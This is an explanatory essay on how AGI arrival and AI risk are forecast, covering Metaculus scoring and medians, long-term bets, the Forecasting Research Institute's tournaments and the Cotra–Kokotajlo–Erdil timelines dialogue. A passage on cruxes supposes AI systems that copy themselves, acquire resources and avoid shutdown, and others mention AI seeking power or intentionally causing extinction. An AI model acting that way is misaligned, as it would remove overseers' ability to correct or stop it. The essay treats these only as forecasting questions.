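- hold a conversation well enough to win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a contest for chatbots that imitate people;
- score at least 90% on a hard version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to;
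- match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

The system must also be "unified", which rules out a chatbot combined with a separate game-playing program. The text describes this as a lower bar than parity with humans. The title has since changed to match, and *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) no longer uses the term AGI.

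The second question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), sets a harder test. The system must pass as human in a two-hour conversation with judges who are trying to identify it as a machine and can send it images and audio. It must answer exam questions in dozens of subjects, with at least 75% correct in each and 90% on average, and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt. It must also control a robot well enough to assemble a complicated model car from instructions.

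### From a curve to a score

Forecasters on Metaculus answer a date question with a probability distribution over the possible dates. They use sliders to shape a bell curve and can add more curves with different weights. A forecaster might put a large curve around 2030 in case present methods work and a small one around 2060 in case they don't. Forecasters can also put probability beyond the end of the scale, which is 2200 for the question on weakly general AI. In August 2025 the combined Metaculus forecast had 2.3% there, which covers both arrival after 2200 and no arrival at all.

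Metaculus needs a scoring rule under which nobody gains by exaggerating. Suppose Ana is 80% sure that something will happen. If her score were simply the probability she gave to the actual outcome, she would expect 0.68 for honestly saying 80% and 0.80 for claiming to be certain. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* therefore uses logarithms. On a yes-or-no question, someone who gave probability $p$ to the actual outcome scores

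$$100\,(1 + \log_2 p),$$

so a forecast of 50% earns nothing either way. With this rule, Ana does best by saying what she believes:

| Ana's forecast | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't | Score she expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | +26 | −32 | +15 |
| 80% | +68 | −132 | +28 |
| 95% | +93 | −332 | +8 |
| 99% | +99 | −564 | −34 |

For questions about dates, the score depends on the logarithm of the height of the forecaster's probability curve on the date the event happened. A narrow curve scores highest if it is centered on that date and lowest if it is far from it.

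Metaculus averages each score over the question's whole scheduled life and counts any time after an early resolution as zero. Without this rule, forecasters could raise their scores by giving "yes" a high probability early on, when only a "yes" can end the question. But the question on weakly general AI doesn't close until 2200. If such a system appears in January 2028, only 8 of the question's 180 years will count, and the best possible score will fall from 183 to about 8. Someone who joined in October 2026 could gain little more than 1 point. Forecasters still do best by reporting what they believe, but they gain very little by thinking hard about the date.

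The community forecast combines everyone's curves and gives recent ones more weight. The $n$th forecast, counting from the oldest, has a weight proportional to $e^{\sqrt{n}}$. With 1,800 forecasts, the newest 60 or so have about half the total weight.

### Why the dates moved

According to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, Metaculus's median forecast for the arrival of weakly general AI was 2050 in early 2020. It later fell from October 2042 to January 2026 in about a year. Metaculus has shown the following medians since then, with quartiles in brackets where available.

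| Time of forecast | Weakly general AI | First general AI |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | | April 2030 (Oct 2026–Apr 2038) |
| August 2025 | April 2027 (Jan 2026–Jun 2030) | July 2032 (Nov 2027–Dec 2041) |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 (Oct 2028–Jun 2045) |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |
| October 2026 | September 2027 (Sep 2026–Nov 2029) | November 2030 (Mar 2028–Oct 2036) |

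Between August 2025 and July 2026, the community's median date for weakly general AI moved 16 months later, although AI was improving quickly on measures such as METR's. The passage of time, rather than growing pessimism, explains the whole shift. Judging by its quartiles, the August 2025 forecast gave a probability of between 35% and 40% to dates before late July 2026. Removing those dates and changing nothing else would have moved the median to around the middle of 2029. The actual median in July 2026 was August 2028, so the community's forecast had become slightly more optimistic.

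By contrast, Metaculus' median date for the first general AI moved more than two years later between its February and August 2025 forecasts, and the passage of time accounts for less than one of those years. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracked well-known forecasters and found that most of those who changed their dates during 2025 also moved them later, but everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved to an earlier date.

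The four criteria for weakly general AI also have little to do with what AI companies are working on. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports a claim by Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, that models had met every criterion except the Atari game by February 2026. He credited the conversation to GPT-4.5, the pronouns to GPT-3 and the exam to GPT-4, but the question requires a single system to meet all four criteria. Outsiders also can't easily check how many SAT exams were in a model's training data. Still, if the game is the main criterion left, the date depends largely on whether a developer chooses to train a general model to play an old video game under unusual restrictions.

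At least one person traded on this, buying "no" in *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* on Manifold, a play-money betting site, because of *Montezuma's Revenge* and the "unified" requirement. The reasons Metaculus users give are less helpful. In October 2025, the "key factors" on Anthony's question included a Chinese war over Taiwan, with 27 votes, and a joke about an AI studying art in Vienna, with 22.

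It isn't clear why both medians then moved so much earlier by October 2026. Forecasters may have changed their minds, but the question on weakly general AI had also gained roughly 100 forecasters since August 2025. Recent forecasts get so much weight that newcomers alone could have moved that question's median.

The lower quartile of the October forecast is 23 September 2026, a date that had already passed with the question still open. Forecasts that people haven't updated may explain some of this. But the question resolves to the day a developer first publicly described the system, even if the judges decide much later, so a forecaster can coherently believe that a qualifying system has already been announced.

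### What exact criteria gain and lose

When two groups forecast the same event, a difference between their dates is less likely to come from definitions. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that in 2022 a panel of superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, gave a 25% chance of general AI by 2048, using Metaculus's definition. In January 2025, Metaculus users gave a 25% chance by 2027. Part of that gap must come from the years between the two forecasts, when ChatGPT appeared, but none of it should come from different ideas of how capable the AI has to be.

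Platforms that use the same criteria can still report different statistics. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies Metaculus's criteria and gave 2036 in April 2026, about three years later than Metaculus's median that February. Manifold's figure is a mean, so the two groups of forecasters may not have disagreed at all.

The bigger problem is that the target may not be what people care about. 80,000 Hours calls the definition of general AI both too strict, because it requires robotics, and too loose, because a system could meet it without being able to carry out long projects or most remote jobs. In October 2025 Metaculus users gave a median of May 2029 for a long, adversarial Turing test on its own, four years before their median for general AI. The requirement to assemble a model car probably accounts for much of the difference. Neither date is a forecast of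 when AI will do office work.

Metaculus also asks how long superintelligent AI will take after weakly general AI. The median answer is 28 months. Adding that to the median date for weakly general AI would put superintelligence in about January 2030, ten months before the median date for the first "general" AI, although the question titles suggest the opposite order. Medians don't strictly add up like this, and only 357 people answered the question on superintelligence, compared with about 1,900 for general AI.

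Even exact criteria leave some room for judgement. If people dispute whether a system is weakly general, the question's author and two AI experts of his choice decide by majority vote. Scores can show who is good at forecasting AGI only after questions like these resolve. Sarma and colleagues name the shortage of resolved forecasts as one of the field's main weaknesses.

### Bets

In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor and the inventor Ray Kurzweil made a bet with a total stake of $20,000. Kapor (2002), in *By 2029 no computer*, predicted that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. The money goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor is right and to Kurzweil's foundation if Kurzweil is.

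Under the rules in Kurzweil's *A wager on the Turing test* (2002), three judges question a computer and three people by text, spending two hours with each. To pass, the computer must convince at least two judges that it is human, and the judges must also rank it at least as human as two of the people.

The rules proved useful in 2014, when the organisers of a much shorter test announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed it. Kurzweil talked to the chatbot, got evasive jokes in reply, and declined to claim victory. Business Insider quotes him complaining of an "era of premature announcements".

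The bet is still open. Barnett (2020), in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, asks Metaculus users who will win, and in October 2025 they gave Kurzweil an 85% chance. In July 2025, traders on Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* gave him a 60% chance. That market requires the Long Now Foundation, which administers the bet, to announce him as the winner, so traders also had to consider whether anyone would organise the test in time.

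If Kurzweil and Kapor each put up half the money, their bet shows only that Kurzweil thought a pass more likely than not and Kapor thought it less likely than not. They could have made the same bet with probabilities of 51% and 49%. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if AGI arrives within ten years. Ana thinks the chance is 76%, so she values the ticket at $76. Ben thinks it is 8%, so he values it at $8. If Ana buys the ticket from Ben for $40, an observer learns only that her probability is above 40% and his is below 40%.

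Long bets also tie up money. If savings earn 5% a year and stakes earn nothing, $100 in ten years is worth $61 today. Ana should then pay at most $47 for her side of the bet and Ben at most $56 for his, which together barely cover the $100 prize. In a ten-year bet, two people can both expect to beat their savings accounts only if their probabilities differ by at least 63 percentage points. For bets longer than about 14 years, no disagreement is large enough. Kurzweil and Kapor's bet lasts 27 years, but they were betting for charity and presumably for their reputations. Investing the stakes would largely solve this problem.

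It would not help if Ana expects money to be nearly useless to her after AGI, because she will be either dead or extremely rich. Let $p$ be her probability of AGI within ten years and $v$ the value to her of a dollar in a world with AGI, compared with a dollar in a world without it. Ignoring interest, the most she should pay for a ticket worth $1 is

$$\frac{pv}{pv + (1-p)}.$$

With $p = 0.76$ and $v = 0.1$, the price is 24 cents. Someone who took it as her probability would conclude that she thinks AGI is unlikely within the decade.

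Ben could get around this by paying first. He gives Ana $100 now, and she repays $200 if there is no AGI after ten years. Ben expects $184 back on average, more than the $163 he would have had by saving the money, while Ana expects to repay only $48 and has the money while she can still enjoy it. However, Ben has to trust her to repay him ten years later.

Short bets avoid most of these problems but still need terms that both sides accept. Manifold's market on weak AGI by the end of 2025 stood at 29% in March 2025, although Metaculus's median date was October 2025 when the market opened. Metaculus's forecast may have moved since then, and the market also required "industry experts" to agree that the milestone had been reached. One user who wanted to make a similar bet rejected this market because they considered industry experts biased.

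## Tournaments that bring opposed forecasters together

A bet shows that two people disagree but doesn't require them to explain why. In 2022 and 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran two studies in which people with opposed views had to argue with each other. It now also surveys a standing panel every month.

The first study, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, ran from June to October 2022. It put 172 questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change to 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Participants forecast individually, debated their forecasts in teams, and could then revise them. Each team also summarized its members' arguments.

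Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that, because nobody could collect a prize for correctly predicting human extinction, most of the prize money rewarded persuasive arguments, correct forecasts of smaller events that might lead to a disaster, and correct guesses about what other forecasters would say. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Tetlock 2022) recommends rewarding such guesses, a method known as reciprocal scoring, for questions that nobody can score in time. The method gives forecasters a reason to think hard about the year 2100, but it rewards them for predicting opinion, so someone who notices an argument that everyone else will miss does better by leaving it out of their forecast.

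Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of debate, and that the groups disagreed most about the long-run threat from AI.

### Two speeds for the same forecast

One question asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, co-author of the 2012–13 survey of AI experts, would have affirmed that AGI exists by 2030, 2050 and 2100. One informed person's judgement took the place of a long list of tests like Metaculus's. Bostrom would be 127 in 2100, so forecasters presumably treated him as a stand-in for expert opinion. Hadshar gives the median answers:

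| Group | Number answering | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 27–32 | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| All experts | 12–15 | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| AI experts only | 5 | 9% | 46% | 87% |

Superforecasters' and experts' forecasts differ by 25 percentage points for 2050 but only 10 for 2100. The two groups seem to disagree about speed, but the narrowing alone is weak evidence of this, because any two forecasts that both approach 100% eventually get close.

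A better test is whether a single difference in speed can account for all three dates. Joining the points with lognormal curves puts the experts' median at about 2053 and the superforecasters' at about 2071, which are waits of 31 and 49 years, a ratio of 1.6. Slowing the experts' whole curve by that factor gives probabilities of about 0.5%, 22% and 70% for the three dates, close to the superforecasters' own forecasts.

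Forecasters in the tournament also predicted when a single AI system would pass a set of tests, including a two-hour Turing test and *Montezuma's Revenge*. The superforecasters' median was 2060, a wait of 38 years, and the experts' was 2046, a wait of 24 years. The superforecasters' wait was again 1.6 times as long as the experts'.

Some of the superforecasters' answers to other questions could serve as inputs to Cotra's model of when developers can afford to train transformative AI. With those inputs and Cotra's own estimate of how much computation is needed, the model gives about a 20% chance by 2050, compared with 46% using Cotra's original inputs. The difference comes entirely from assumptions about how fast computation becomes affordable. The two results nearly match the probabilities that the superforecasters and the experts, respectively, gave for an announcement by Bostrom. Some of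 the match must be luck, because an affordable training run and such an announcement are different events.

Some forecasters in the tournament disagreed about whether current AI research is leading to AGI at all, as well as how fast it is progressing. One team's summary recorded the view that present AI research is "a dead end for AGI". Another team thought its members differed mainly in how much weight they gave to the latest models compared with 75 years of often over-optimistic predictions. It also suggested deferring somewhat to Cotra, Kurzweil and Metaculus, so the tournament's forecasts are not fully independent of theirs.

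The wording of the question mattered more than who was answering. In a survey after the tournament, the institute asked for the chance of AGI by 2070, defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or an equally profound transformation. Superforecasters gave 13% and experts 25%. On the Bostrom question, the curves pass through about 48% for superforecasters and 69% for experts in 2070.

The comparison isn't exact, because many more people answered the survey (78 superforecasters and 59 experts) and they weren't rewarded for accuracy. But ChatGPT came out while the survey was running, and if that had any effect, it should have raised the answers.

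The survey also asked whether world output would grow by more than 15% in some year by 2070. Superforecasters gave this a 3.8% chance and experts 16%. The groups disagreed more about what AI would do to the economy than about whether AGI would exist. The experts' odds were about five times the superforecasters' for this growth, compared with about twice for AGI.

### Looking for cruxes

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the second study, which tried to find out why the groups disagreed about the danger. At the end of the tournament, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly engaged with the arguments for worrying.

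In April and May 2023 the institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find evidence that would change their minds. It recruited 11 "sceptics", of whom nine were superforecasters, and 11 "concerned" participants, mostly on the recommendation of staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study. The institute chose these people because they disagreed, so their numbers don't show how common either view is.

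The median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. The two had to summarise each other's views before they looked for cruxes together. By the end, each group could state the other's best arguments well.

The two groups still disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them said they did so because politicians and the public were starting to take the risk seriously after the release of GPT-4, so the calls don't explain those three changes.

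The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of which would be settled by 2030. Everyone made quick forecasts on 33 of them and spent about an hour each on four longer questions. For each crux, they gave the probability that it would happen and the probability of catastrophe if it did. Rosenberg and colleagues worked out the probability of catastrophe if it didn't.

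They scored each crux by how much of a person's uncertainty it should remove. Let $U$ be the catastrophe and $C$ the crux, and measure the uncertainty in a probability $p$ by its entropy,

$$H(p) = -p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p),$$

which is zero at 0% and 100% and highest at 50%. The crux's score, as a share of the most it could be, is then

$$1-\frac{P(C)\,H\big(P(U\mid C)\big)+P(\text{not }C)\,H\big(P(U\mid \text{not }C)\big)}{H\big(P(U)\big)}.$$

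Suppose Ana gives catastrophe a 20% chance and a certain crux a 35% chance. She would raise her 20% to 28% if the crux happened and lower it to 15.7% if it didn't. The entropy of her forecast is 0.500 now and should average 0.490 once she knows whether the crux happened. The crux's score is the reduction, about 2%. A crux that settled whether the catastrophe would happen would score 100%.

A crux scores well only if its outcome is uncertain and would change the forecaster's mind. The median sceptic would raise their estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1.3% if AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. But the median sceptic gave that only a 0.25% chance of happening, so the crux scored almost nothing.

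The typical concerned participant's best personal crux scored about 5%, and the typical sceptic's about 10%. Low scores are partly unavoidable for people who are already nearly certain. Someone who forecasts 0.1% can't, without contradiction, expect more than a 10% chance of moving to 1% or above, because their possible future forecasts have to average 0.1%.

The two groups also found different evidence informative. Among the questions that would be settled by 2030, the concerned group would learn most from those about research into keeping AI under control, and the sceptics from those about lethal technologies and AI seeking power. Each group's highest-scoring question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For sceptics, it was whether superforecasters would become much more worried. For concerned participants, it was whether three of five named safety researchers would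 halve their estimates, which would not change the median sceptic's view at all.

### How much a crux would narrow the gap

A second score measures how much a crux should reduce the disagreement between two people. The best question on this score was whether METR, which tests AI systems, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down in the wild. It scored highest for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant, counting both its quick and longer versions.

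Rosenberg and colleagues work through the pair with the median score, under the pseudonyms Blake and Yael:

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of METR's finding | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Catastrophe, now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Catastrophe, if METR finds it | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Catastrophe, if it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

To find the expected gap, they combine Blake's and Yael's probabilities for the finding using the geometric mean of the odds, which gives 22%. Weighting the two possible gaps by that probability gives 21.7 points, one point less than the original gap. They print 21.48 instead, apparently because they took 5.35% off the original gap. That percentage is this pair's score, which comes from a logarithmic measure of disagreement and doesn't apply directly to percentage points. On either calculation, the best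 short-term crux would leave about 95% of the disagreement in place.

The expected narrowing also comes almost entirely from Yael. She thinks METR is more likely to find these abilities than the combined figure of 22%. If the combined figure is right, METR probably won't find them, and she will become less worried. By her own figures, she should expect no change on average. If METR does find these abilities, she and Blake will be further apart than before.

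One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post about the study asked whether avoiding shutdown, in this crux, meant paying several cloud companies to host spare copies or the much harder task of breaking into secure computing clusters. The concerned group's median probability for the finding was 40% when they spent ten minutes on the question and 25% when they spent an hour on a slightly different wording.

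The answers to some questions would push the groups further apart. The concerned group gave a 43% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year by 2070, and the sceptics gave 2%, with no overlap between the two groups' answers. Observing such growth would settle that disagreement, but participants would still disagree about what it implied. Ten of the 22 thought it would make catastrophe more likely, since an AI that produces so much wealth must be powerful, while eight thought it would make catastrophe less likely, since such an AI may also be under control.

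Rosenberg and colleagues asked about one crux at a time, so they couldn't say how much of the gap several cruxes would explain together. Adding the cruxes' individual scores doesn't work, because many of the cruxes are signs of the same thing.

Conditional trees are one way to address this. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes them as simplified Bayes nets. They resemble the net behind The Uncertain Future, except that the experts choose the questions instead of filling in numbers on someone else's diagram. An expert picks an early event, gives its probability, and then considers what would matter next if it happened and if it didn't. Each branch ends with a probability for the ultimate question. A full tree needs seven probabilities for two yes-or-no events and 31 for four, so the trees have to be simplified.

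Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) reports a study that ran from May 2022 to October 2023 with 21 AI experts and a group of skilled generalists. The study began before the adversarial collaboration and supplied some of the collaboration's candidate cruxes. Its ultimate question was whether AI would reduce the human population to below 5,000 before 2100. Metaculus then invited the public to make two forecasts of this outcome for each of the four most informative earlier questions, one for each possible answer.

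A tree is still most useful to people who think in roughly the same terms. *All forecasting is conditional forecasting*, a later LessWrong post, objects to comparing people by their answers to a shared list of conditional questions, because people who disagree often see the world differently to begin with. It suggests using the other person's breakdown of the problem with one's own probabilities. If the resulting forecast is still far from the other person's, the two disagree about the probabilities; if it is close, they disagreed because they had broken the problem down differently.

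### A thousand years

The deadline of 2100 makes it hard to tell whether the sceptics thought a disaster was unlikely or merely distant. At a participant's suggestion, Rosenberg and colleagues asked about longer periods and a wider set of bad outcomes. These were extinction caused by AI, the loss of half the population, and a fall in average well-being to below 4 out of 10. The median answers were:

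| First bad outcome | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100–2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200–3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

The last row implies a total risk of 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. Adding up the sceptics' three periods gives almost 40%, because medians don't have to add up. Either way, the groups are close. The sceptics' risk is about 10 percentage points a century until 2100, 12 in the next century, and between 2 and 3 a century after that. This is far from even, though Rosenberg and colleagues say that the sceptics spread their risk more evenly over the thousand years than the concerned group does. The sceptics seem to expect the most dangerous period about a century later than the concerned group.

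The two groups apparently had different disasters in mind, which weakens this as an example of disagreement about timing. The concerned group's median probability that AI would intentionally cause extinction by 2100 was 12%, 600 times the sceptics' 0.02%. For a large drop in well-being because people misuse AI, the concerned group's median was 2% and the sceptics' was 4%. A sceptic who fears widespread misery in 2150 and a concerned participant who fears extinction in 2050 can give the same total probability, even though they disagree about the kind of disaster as well as the date.

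The groups agreed about capability. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work. But they disagreed about what would follow. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450, with three of the 11 sceptics answering "never".

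The sceptics argued that a few important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that society might choose not to deploy powerful AI. All three are reasons to expect delay, though the last could also mean that powerful AI is never deployed.

### The first answers

By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the original tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports the probability each group had given to what happened in AI. The first three outcomes are scores on tests of mathematics, knowledge of many subjects, and reading comprehension.

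| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI. In late 2022, the superforecasters' median date for the Olympiad gold was 2035 and the experts' was 2030, which meant waits of about 12 and 7 years. It took less than 3. The experts gave each of the four outcomes between two and four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. Multiplying the four ratios would favour the experts by 65 to 1, but that treats the results as independent, and all four mostly reflect the same rapid improvement in language models. The evidence probably favours the experts by much closer to what a single question gives, between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1.

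This has some bearing on when AGI will arrive, because the groups' AGI forecasts differed mainly in speed. It suggests that both groups' dates were too late, the superforecasters' more so. But progress on exam-style tests may not carry over to everything Bostrom would want to see before calling a system AGI.

The experts may also have been less wrong about AI simply because they expected faster progress in technology generally. That tendency made them less accurate on climate technology. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts were also less accurate than the superforecasters on the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity.

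Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the typical individual in either group did no better than a rule that assumed nothing would change. The Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between participants' accuracy and their views on the risks by 2100. This gives little reason to trust either side more about the long run, but it doesn't show that skill at forecasting AI is irrelevant, because only some of the questions were about AI. Many of the others concerned rare events or slow trends, where predicting no change scored well.

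The AI results are even less informative about catastrophe. In the adversarial collaboration, participants had considered whether AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030. The answer had no value for the median sceptic and scored 0.3% for the median concerned participant. In effect, neither side had expected a success like the Olympiad gold to change its view of the danger much.

The next large set of questions resolves in 2030, including the first on whether Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and the five AI experts gave it 9%. If he has, someone who began by trusting both groups equally should favour the experts by 9 to 1, but if he hasn't, they should favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1.

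## Three forecasters with medians of 4, 13 and 40 years

Forecasters can also look for cruxes without a tournament. In November 2023, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, Daniel Kokotajlo of OpenAI and Ege Erdil of the research group Epoch AI spent three hours writing the dialogue *AI Timelines* with Oliver Habryka, who questioned them about why their forecasts differed. The three forecasters had each already spent at least hundreds of hours on the subject.

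Kokotajlo's median forecast was that AI able to do 99% of the jobs that were then fully remote would arrive in 4 years. Cotra's median was 13 years and Erdil's was 40, each about three times the one before.

### How far scaling carries

Kokotajlo and Cotra both started from Tom Davidson's extension of Cotra's model of training computation, but Kokotajlo thought AGI would need a few orders of magnitude less computation than Cotra expected. This had a large effect on the date because training computation was about to become harder to increase. In 2023 companies could train much larger models just by buying more of the chips already on sale, but within a few years they would need new chip factories. Kokotajlo thought AI would probably reach the milestone before then, and Cotra gave that about a 25% chance.

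Cotra doubted that they could settle this by argument. She wrote that moving from 25% to 50% takes only one bit of evidence, and that one bit is easy to find. The exact figure is about 1.6 bits, since the odds triple, but that is still very little evidence to separate medians nine years apart.

Erdil said that if he trusted this kind of model, he would agree with Cotra. But he gave it only a 50% chance of capturing most of what matters. If it was wrong, he saw no other clear path to AGI, so he expected a long wait, as he would for any technology that seems possible but that nobody has a concrete plan to build.

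Erdil's forecast is therefore roughly half Cotra's and half something much slower. Cotra gave about a 15% chance to progress as slow as Erdil's median or slower, which suggests she put about 85% on the milestone arriving within 40 years. For Erdil's total to be 50% by then, the probability in the slower half of his forecast can be only about 15%. Erdil attributed the gap between 13 and 40 years to doubt about whether scaling leads to AGI. That is a difference in direction, even though he was confident that people would build AGI eventually.

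### Learning something new

Cotra's 2020 report gave a lot of weight to training on long tasks, which takes a lot of compute. Kokotajlo thought developers could do nearly all the training on short tasks, and by 2023 Cotra mostly agreed. Kokotajlo imagined 100 trillion examples of predicting the next moment, followed by at most 100 million tasks lasting a million seconds (about 12 days) each.

Cotra still thought language models were poor at learning skills unlike those in their training, whereas people evolved to hunt on the savannah and can learn to run companies. She expected developers to train AI directly to do AI research. She compared such systems to grizzly bears, which are born with an instinct for catching salmon, and thought they could speed up the research without being quick learners in general. She expected the gaps in their abilities to cause a lot of extra work, while Erdil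 thought the gaps would keep AI from replacing people in much of the economy.

Cotra proposed a test in which developers train a system to learn new video games, using platform games, adventures and visual novels, then give it a first-person shooter, a type it has never seen. The system passes if it plays decently after the equivalent of an hour's practice. Erdil said that a pass in 2025 would move him substantially towards Cotra's view. A pass would have moved Cotra towards Kokotajlo's view, but Kokotajlo did not consider it a crux for himself.

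A reader later suggested Google DeepMind's SIMA, an early research model that plays several 3D games, as a candidate. But when Cotra and Erdil explained in the comments why their forecasts had changed, neither mentioned games.

### Delays that nobody planned for

Cotra and Erdil both thought Kokotajlo had not allowed enough for Hofstadter's law, the joke that everything takes longer than you expect, even when you allow for Hofstadter's law. Erdil allows for it by multiplying the expected wait, whereas Kokotajlo preferred to add about three years.

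Kokotajlo argued that people underestimate delays when they imagine a series of steps, but not when they extend a trend. For example, nobody halves the slope of Moore's law to allow for bad planning. He had already doubled the timeline of his most optimistic scenario, moving it from 2025 to 2027, and he found it very implausible that he should add another 15 years. His argument depends on there being a trend that leads to AGI, which Erdil doubted.

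As evidence for delay, Cotra noted that useful products had taken two years longer than she expected. Kokotajlo admitted he had overestimated how hard companies would push. But he thought AI companies would use automated engineers themselves long before the rest of the economy did, and that his part of OpenAI could work about ten times faster with them. Cotra expected such a speed-up only after people had spent time fitting the new systems into their work.

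Kokotajlo and Erdil later found a more precise test of their disagreement over dinner. Kokotajlo, a philosopher, designs machine-learning experiments but can't program them, so he needs engineers. He thought AI would probably be able to replace those engineers within 4 years, while Erdil thought it probably wouldn't within 15.

### How the predictions turned out

Erdil also thought AI might win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in five years, and that a single AI company might have revenue of about $30 billion a year in ten years. AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025, after less than two years. According to Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (August 2026), one company's annualised revenue had reached more than twice Erdil's figure in under three years.

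Both things happened at least about three times as fast as he had expected. If he had shortened his whole forecast in proportion, his median would have matched Cotra's original 13 years. But in early 2025, when the gold medal looked close and revenue was rising quickly, he cut his median only from 40 years to 30. He explained that AI's ability to plan and stay coherent over long tasks had improved only about as fast as he expected. This is consistent with his 2023 expectation that AI would be valuable before it could replace workers.

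Cotra had funded tests made of tasks that take experts between 15 minutes and a few hours, and AI systems were mastering these tests about twice as fast as she had predicted. But she had also expected to have an assistant by then that could book flights and shop for her, and she was getting almost no use from AI agents. She wrote that if such assistants had arrived along with the fast progress on tests, her forecast would have matched Kokotajlo's. He gave their absence little weight because he had never expected them to come long before superintelligence.

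### Six stages

Erdil distrusted detailed arguments for extraordinary conclusions, including his own. Kokotajlo thought models and debates were much better guides than this caution. To find out exactly where they disagreed, Kokotajlo wrote a six-stage scenario and asked what probability of AGI by 2027 each of them would give after seeing each stage happen.

| Stage | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
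| Before it starts | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| 1. Early 2024: a larger model that can use a computer | 50% | 28% | 6% |
| 2. Late 2024: a popular general-purpose agent | 65% | 37% | 12% |
| 3. Early 2025: a better one that plays some new games | 70% | 50% | 15% |
| 4. Late 2025: millions treat AI as a coworker | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| 5. Early 2026: AI does nearly all the research at its company | 95% | 87% | 95% |
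| 6. Late 2026: superintelligence | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Converted to odds, these percentages show that reaching stage 4 would multiply Kokotajlo's odds by 9, Cotra's by 12 and Erdil's by nearly 7. The three agreed fairly well on how strong the evidence from the first four stages would be, but they would still disagree afterwards because they had started so far apart. Reaching stage 5 would then roughly double Kokotajlo's and Cotra's odds but multiply Erdil's by 44.

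Erdil's jump depended on his reading of stage 5, which he had taken to mean that AI could run almost the whole company. Cotra pointed out that AI might only be doing the technical research under human managers. Erdil replied that in that case he might raise his 30% only slightly or not at all.

In 2026 Kokotajlo judged that the world had roughly reached stage 4, a few months later than in the scenario, although AI systems still weren't learning continually from their work. Another commenter thought stages 2 and 3 had taken about 1.7 times as long as in the scenario, and expected stage 4 at the end of 2026. If the later stages stretched by the same factor, superintelligence would arrive in mid-2028. Kokotajlo stressed that the scenario had never been his median forecast.

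Erdil had warned in 2023 that the stages were too vague to judge, and he thought events had proved him right. He could no longer remember what he had meant by stage 4, but he did not give superintelligence a 30% chance over the next few years. Progress since 2023 seemed to him faster than in 75–80% of the futures he had considered, which was not surprising enough to justify moving from 6% to 30%.

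### Where the medians went

Erdil's median for remote work has since moved to 2045. The Dwarkesh Podcast describes him and Tamay Besiroglu, his co-founder at the automation company Mechanize, as having "2045+ timelines", and says they still expect explosive economic growth. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that Kokotajlo's median had already moved later by the time the two published their co-authored scenario AI 2027. By early 2026, Kokotajlo's median was 2030 for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

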